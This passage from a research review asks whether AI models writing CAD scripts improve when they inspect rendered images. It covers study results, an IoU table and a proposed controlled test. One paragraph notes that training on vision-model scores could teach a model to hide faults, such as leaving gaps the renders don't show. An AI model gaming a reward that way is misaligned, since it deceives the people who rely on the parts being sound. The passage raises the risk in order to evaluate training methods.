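The models were less reliable at recognising bad objects than at choosing the better of two. Visitors called both objects bad in 8% of the pairs. When shown renders, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6% of the pairs, and the other three models in less than 2%. Yet when three of these models inspected their own objects one at a time, they asked for changes to nearly all of them. Whether the models found fault seems to have depended heavily on how they were asked.

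INTELLECT-3 is the most puzzling case. Qwen2.5-VL's rating of INTELLECT-3's parts rose from 0.60 to 0.82 over two rounds, more than for any other model, although only 29% of the designs produced a mesh. de Curtò and colleagues conclude that a part can look right and still fail as geometry. The drone frame shows that this can happen, but there may be a simpler explanation for INTELLECT-3. A design without a mesh cannot be rendered, so Qwen2.5-VL may have rated only the minority of designs that worked, and those could easily have been the simplest ones.

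### Pictures of the target and pictures in training

A benefit from giving a model a reference image is not evidence that checking renders helps. A reference image shows the model what it is supposed to build and can supply information that the request leaves out, whereas a render shows what the model has built.

In *From Intent to Execution*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL to write CAD code with and without reference images. The table shows the IoU for everyday descriptions and for structured specifications like those an engineer might write.

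| Training | Everyday descriptions (%) | Structured specifications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 49.5 | 50.3 |
| Code and reference images | 50.1 | 51.7 |
| Code and written reasoning | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Code, written reasoning and reference images | 63.9 | 64.5 |

The images added 0.6 to 3.1 points, while written reasoning added at least 11 points in the same comparisons. Niu and colleagues suggest that an image helps resolve ambiguity in a vague description. The largest gain from images did come with everyday descriptions when the model also reasoned in writing. But without written reasoning, images helped more with the structured specifications, so the pattern is unclear.

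Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to 72.3% and 78.7% by rewarding code that ran, produced a solid that overlapped with the correct one, and received a good rating from GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o rated only the code, this improvement came from measuring the object and did not require renders.

Other methods do train on visual feedback, as Mallis and colleagues note. In a simple version, the model writes several scripts, software renders the results, a vision model scores the renders, and training favours the scripts that scored best. This could teach the model about faults that are hard to measure, but it could also teach it to score well by hiding faults, for instance by leaving gaps where the renders don't show them. One of these methods produced the vision-model rating that agreed with people's ranking 68% of the time, so a reward based on that rating would often favour the wrong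 part.

A model can also be given a generated picture of the target. Gao and colleagues used an image generator to turn each written description into a photograph, then gave six models both. Four of them scored higher than with the description alone. But failed scripts counted as zero, and those four models also wrote more scripts that ran. Dividing each score by the share of scripts that ran gives the average for working scripts, which was lower with the photograph for all six models. For Gemma 4 31B, it fell from 0.174 to 0.152. Some of the extra working scripts may have been for harder objects, which would lower the average, but there is no sign that the photograph improved the shapes.

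### A fair test

A fair test would give every run the same starting script, revision limit and instructions about when to stop. One group of runs would receive renders of the current object. Another would receive no image, only the instruction to check the script again. A third would receive a wrong image, such as a render of a different attempt at the same request, with no warning that it was wrong.

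Suppose a model gets another attempt at fixing a chair whose seat floats 5 cm above its legs. If it closes the gap more often with a render than without one, the picture has helped. If it does so equally often, the extra attempt is enough to explain any improvement. A third group gets a wrong image, which shows a sound chair. A model that relies on the image should then leave the gap alone, while one that works from the code should still find it. The test needs all three groups because a wrong image may do harm even if a true one brings no benefit, as happened with Yan and colleagues' corrupted drawings of 3D scenes. Barkley, Mallis, de Curtò, Gao and their colleagues did not include a wrong image in their tests.

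The starting scripts should contain known faults of different kinds and sizes, including gaps of 5 mm and 5 cm, a missing leg, and a misplaced leg. Otherwise most objects may pass immediately, as in Barkley and colleagues' experiment, and leave only a dozen to compare. Some scripts should produce sound chairs, to show how often the model makes unnecessary changes.

The scoring should not depend on the inspector or on the kind of feedback under test. People who can rotate the object could judge its overall shape, and programs the model has never seen could check for the planted faults. Because images take more compute to process than text, it would also help to give the runs without images enough extra attempts to match the compute used by the runs with them.

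### Which faults, models and tasks benefit

Looking at renders is most likely to help with large, visible mistakes that leave the measurements plausible. The best evidence is the fall in mean Chamfer distance in Barkley and colleagues' experiment, although it rests on few parts. Looking is less useful for exact dimensions and narrow gaps, which software can measure, and it can't help when a script produces no image.

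Looking at renders should matter more when the request gives the model little to check by calculation. An engineer's drawing gives the size of every hole, and Wu and colleagues' models improved their parts by rereading the drawing. A request for a crab includes no measurements to check. The gains on objects made from text in Gao and colleagues' experiment fit this expectation, but they are small, and the experiment had no comparison group that got extra attempts without pictures.

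The model that inspects the render probably has to be capable. In the experiment with the largest benefit, the judge, Opus, was stronger than the model that wrote the code. Gao and colleagues tested self-inspection only on Gemini Flash models and Gemma, not on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus, which wrote more reliable scripts, so their results may understate what newer models can do with a render. But a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes in its first draft, so there are fewer for it to catch in a render.

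de Curtò and colleagues suggest using cheap numerical checks first and saving the visual critic for valuable or ambiguous parts. This seems sensible, since measurements cost almost nothing, even though their own comparison doesn't establish it.
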